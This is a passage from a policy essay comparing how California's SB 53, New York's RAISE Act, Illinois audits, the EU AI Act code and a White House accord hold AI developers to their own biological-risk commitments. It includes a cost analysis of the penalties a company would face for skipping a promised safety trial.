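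The law excludes information that a user could get in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model. For the purposes of this definition, a developer therefore can't argue that a dangerous answer adds little because other models would give it too.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding but doesn't require them to be adequate. It sets the severity of the harm but not the probability of that harm that a company may accept. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it chooses those thresholds itself. If its framework allows the release of a model that would double a novice's chance of making a weapon, the state can't punish the developer under SB 53 for following that framework.

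Some of the law's duties do not depend on the company's thresholds. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also give the staff who assess such risks an anonymous way to report a danger, and may not punish them for telling the authorities. These protections matter because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published statement is false.

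A company can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This is a real gain because, as Stelling and colleagues had complained, outsiders can't tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise if companies don't explain their changes. However, the attorney general can't reject the new version for being too lax.

### New York and Illinois

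New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon. This would have set a legal limit, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

The final version of New York's law dropped the prohibition and closely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates a specialised oversight office in the state's financial services department that can question companies, but each company will still choose its own biological thresholds.

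Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company skipped a test or left a filter off, even if neither the company nor a whistleblower discloses it. It can't do much about a lax framework if the auditor only checks that the company followed it. The audits will be most valuable if auditors can also report whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, as METR already does. The quality of the first audits will depend on who is qualified to carry them out, and there are few such people in biology.

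A federal law could replace parts of these state laws. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic for Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin objected that it would also have set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, and that in June he had publicly called for the government to have the power to block releases. These positions are hard to reconcile with Calvin's reading of the draft. The wording of any bill Anthropic openly supports will be better evidence of what it wants.

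### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

The code requires every signatory to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. For each of these risks, the company must set criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable levels based at least on what the model can do, and the company must justify them and allow a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

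The company still drafts its own limit, but unlike in California, it has to give its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question whether the criteria are adequate. This comes closer to Bovens's definition than anything in the American laws, because the regulator can judge the promise itself as well as whether the company keeps it. But the code does not require a numerical probability, so a company can comply by setting another capability threshold.

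The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, no fine over biological risk was publicly known under either the European rules or SB 53. It is too early to tell whether this is because the authorities are lenient, the companies are complying or nobody has found a violation.

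### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to maintain internal controls and to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

A company that broke the accord would face no fine, and no court could order it to comply. The accord also sets no biological threshold. A company could hire an auditor to examine its cyber security, never ask anyone to assess biological risk, and still say it had kept its word.

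METR's access is not good evidence that the accord works either. Anthropic cites the accord in announcing the access, but Amodei had made the commitment 17 days before the signing. The evidence would be stronger if a company that had previously refused outside evaluation now accepted it. The president could also increase the accord's influence by buying AI services only from companies that honour it, although that would require a published test of compliance.

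### What a broken promise would cost

Suppose a company has promised in its published framework to run a trial with novices before releasing any model more capable than its last. The trial would cost $5 million and delay the launch, so the company skips it and releases a new model.

| Rules | Who could act | Possible penalty | If the company changed its promise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | It would have to publish the change and its reasons |
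| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and restrictions on the model | The AI Office could find the new framework inadequate |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | Nothing |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. If it thought it had a 20% chance of being caught, the expected cost of one violation in California would be $200,000, far less than the cost of the trial. The largest European fine would be $300 million, and a 20% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $60 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the trial under California's rule, but would run it under the European rule if it expected the Commission to impose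 a fine near the maximum.

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. A team with employee-like access would probably notice a missing trial, and its published report could alert the attorney general or the Commission. METR's presence at Anthropic could therefore make the law more effective, even though METR has no legal power. But Anthropic can end the arrangement, and a company that planned to break its promises would be unlikely to start one. A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to give reviewers such access to assess biological risk, and by giving the reviewers, not the company, the final say over what they publish.
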